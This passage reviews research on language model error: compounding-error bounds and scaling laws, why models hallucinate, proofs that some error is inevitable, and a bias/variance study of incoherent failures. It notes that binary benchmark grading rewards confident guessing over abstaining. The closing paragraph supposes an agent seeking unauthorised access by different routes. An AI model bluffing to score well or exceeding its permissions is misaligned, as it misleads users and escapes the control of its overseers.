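A model that always chose the opposite of what the wording suggested would be right only 10% of the time, yet its answers would contain as much information as those of the best model. Majumdar derives a lower bound on the failure rate from R*, but for the first case in the table the bound is −0.53, which is uninformative because a failure rate cannot be negative. The bound is useful only for outputs with high entropy and few acceptable alternatives. The ceiling also does not depend on how much computation a task requires. A large number determines its prime factors, so factoring has a ceiling of 1 even when no model can do it in a reasonable time.

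### Dependence between tokens and the role of a verifier

Majumdar assumes that each token a model generates has at least a probability ε of introducing an unacceptable error, and proves that the probability of success over L tokens is at most e^(−εL). Smaller errors can also use up part of the allowed tolerance and make later failures more likely. The paper accounts for this drift with a factor γ(L) and states the bound γ(L)e^(−εL), but its proof supports only the weaker bound γ(L)e^(−εL/2). When εL = 1, the exponential factor in the weaker bound is 0.61, compared with 0.37 in the stated one.

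How far an error spreads depends on the *dependency kernel*, which measures how much the tokens at each pair of positions reveal about each other when the prompt and all the other tokens are known. Majumdar argues that dependencies in code are mostly local, as with matching brackets, while rhyme and tone connect distant parts of a poem. With local dependencies, γ(L) is at least e^(−c₁L), and with dense ones it is at most 2e^(−c₂L). Both bounds allow exponential decay, so unless c₁ is small enough compared with c₂, they don't prove that code is more robust than poetry. The paper doesn't measure these constants for real text.

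These results also assume that later tokens never undo an error, so they do not apply to models that correct mistakes in their chain of thought before answering.

Majumdar adds a perfect verifier, which inspects the text so far and replaces a faulty part. Such a verifier can only reduce the harm from drift. It works best when errors are visible early, as syntax errors are, and is less useful when quality depends on text not yet written.

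A verifier can also choose among finished answers. If a model solves a problem on 5% of independent tries, 50 tries have a 92% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A perfect verifier would find it, but a majority vote could easily choose a more common wrong answer.

### The derived scaling formula

Majumdar uses the same kernel, averaged over tasks, to derive a scaling law:

L(N, D) = max(A/N^α, B/D^β) + H(Y|X)

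Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and H(Y|X) the uncertainty that remains given the prompt. The derivation ranks patterns in the data by strength. The kth pattern has strength k^(−ν), and failing to learn it adds about k^(−μ) to the loss.

1. With D tokens, a model can learn roughly the first D^(1/ν) patterns.
2. The patterns after the first K add about K^(−(μ−1)) to the loss, so β = (μ − 1)/ν.
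3. Representing pattern k is assumed to cost k^ν units of capacity, so the first K patterns cost about K^(ν+1). If capacity grows as N^(1/d), then α = (μ − 1)/(d(ν + 1)).

The ratio α/β is therefore ν/(d(ν + 1)). The replication of the Chinchilla fit gives about 0.95, which Majumdar considers consistent with d near 1 and a moderately large ν. But with d = 1, ν must be about 19. If the power law held from the first pattern, the second pattern would be more than 500,000 times weaker than the first. The paper's appendix suggests d ≈ 2 as a rough estimate for transformers, which would limit the ratio to 0.5.

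Majumdar doesn't measure μ, ν or d independently, so the formula doesn't yet predict the exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues, by contrast, predicted an exponent from statistics of text. Majumdar's formula also assumes that training behaves like kernel regression, as it does in the lazy regime, where features barely change.

Taking the maximum instead of the usual sum changes the prediction. If model size is the bottleneck, the maximum formula predicts almost no benefit from more data, while the Chinchilla formula still predicts some. The two formulas have the same form only when both terms are of similar size, and even then they can differ by a constant factor. Training runs with very unbalanced model and data sizes could distinguish the two formulas.

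### Why models state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces errors such as invented birthdays to the difficulty of telling true statements from plausible false ones. Missing information in the prompt doesn't explain an invented birthday, since each person has only one.

In a hypothetical test, half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. A language model can serve as a classifier by accepting as true every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements.

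1. Suppose the classifier accepts a share s of the false statements. Each has a probability above 1/E, so the model generates them with a total probability of at least s.
2. Suppose it rejects a share m of the true examples. If the model is calibrated, it also generates statements below the threshold with probability about m. True statements can account for at most V/E of this, so the rest are false.
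3. The classifier's error rate is (s + m)/2. Adding the two parts gives

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ.

The calibration gap δ is the difference between the share of generated statements above the threshold and the share of training statements above it. Ordinary training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by a common factor and rescaling the rest.

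The classification error is hard to reduce for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the training examples are facts that appear exactly once, a calibrated model should err on roughly 20% of questions about patternless facts. This follows from Alan Turing's estimate that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new.

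The full theorem subtracts 2/364 for birthdays, because there are two valid responses (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. It also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a billion examples, the bound is 18.9%, less δ. With a million, it is 7.7%, less δ, so the rule of thumb gives a strong guarantee only with a lot of data.

Errors can also come from a poor fit between the model and the task. This is how Kalai and colleagues explain why DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", since the tokens don't show individual letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted correctly.

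### Grading that rewards guessing

Further training can make a model less calibrated and more likely to answer "I don't know", so the theorem doesn't imply that a finished system must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a database with a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and decline all others.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that hallucinations persist partly because of how benchmarks grade answers. When a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for abstaining.

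*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0, so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2). A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain. The argument about incentives is sound, but it is not experimental evidence that changing benchmarks would reduce hallucinations.

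### Proofs that some error is inevitable

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims more broadly that no language model can avoid hallucinating altogether. One proof uses Cantor's diagonalisation method. It lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question i as something other than model i's answer, so every model is wrong at least once.

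The construction sets the answers after the models are fixed, so it doesn't show that any model must be wrong about arithmetic or birthdays. Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model can be made to fail infinitely often, but the index in their proof, k mod (k + 1), equals k, so the proof again guarantees only one failure per model. Going through the models in the order 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 and so on would repair the proof, because every model would recur infinitely often.

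Another proof concerns a real problem, deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for every program. If a model made only finitely many mistakes, a programmer could fix them by adding a table of the correct answers, and the result would be an algorithm that solves the problem. Every model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. A model that may abstain can avoid false answers, but it still can't solve the problem.

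Even infinitely many errors can be extremely rare. A model that failed only on powers of ten would have infinitely many failures, but just seven among the whole numbers from one to a million. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, similarly shows that any model that gives every string a positive probability will sometimes produce a falsehood, but the probability of a falsehood could be too small to matter. The singleton bound is more useful because it estimates an error rate, although it covers only calibrated models and facts without a pattern.

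### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two models with the same error rate can fail differently. One may give the same wrong answer every time, while the other changes its answer between tries. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these cases by writing

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between tries. One measure of *incoherence* is variance divided by total error, which is bias² plus variance. Suppose a model's code passes a test on 60% of tries, with a pass counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Then bias² is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 and variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The total error is 0.40, so the incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6.

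They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, usually sampling at least 30 answers per question. The tasks covered science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), software repair (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. Across all these tasks, answers became less consistent as reasoning or sequences of actions grew longer. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent, although accuracy was similar.

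The effect of model size depended on difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy MMLU questions but tended to become more incoherent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. Among small transformers trained to imitate an optimiser descending a quadratic loss, larger models had lower bias and variance, but bias fell faster with size, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

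Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. In the 60% example, averaging eight independent answers lowers the variance from 0.24 to 0.03 and the incoherence from 0.6 to 0.16. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as expected. Agents often can't use this method because they can't undo their actions and try again. Raising the reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly in every model except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning isn't always less consistent.

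Incoherence, the ratio of variance to total error, can be misleading. For a single pass-or-fail test with pass rate p, the total squared error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence equals p. A model that improves from 10% to 60% on that test becomes more "incoherent" by definition. Across many tests, the ratio also depends on how the remaining failures are distributed. The SWE-bench results use squared error, but the main multiple-choice results use a measure based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which incoherence needn't equal the pass rate.

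The correlation with length also doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. The reasoning on a particular try may run longer because it has already become confused. Hägele and colleagues didn't investigate the mechanism.

They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence for this is limited, because a consistent mistake on a science question may reflect a misconception rather than a goal. They also say that their tasks had no serious mismatch between the training objective and what people wanted, and that bias could dominate where such a mismatch exists. High variance doesn't rule out a stable goal, because an agent could seek unauthorised access by a different route on every try.
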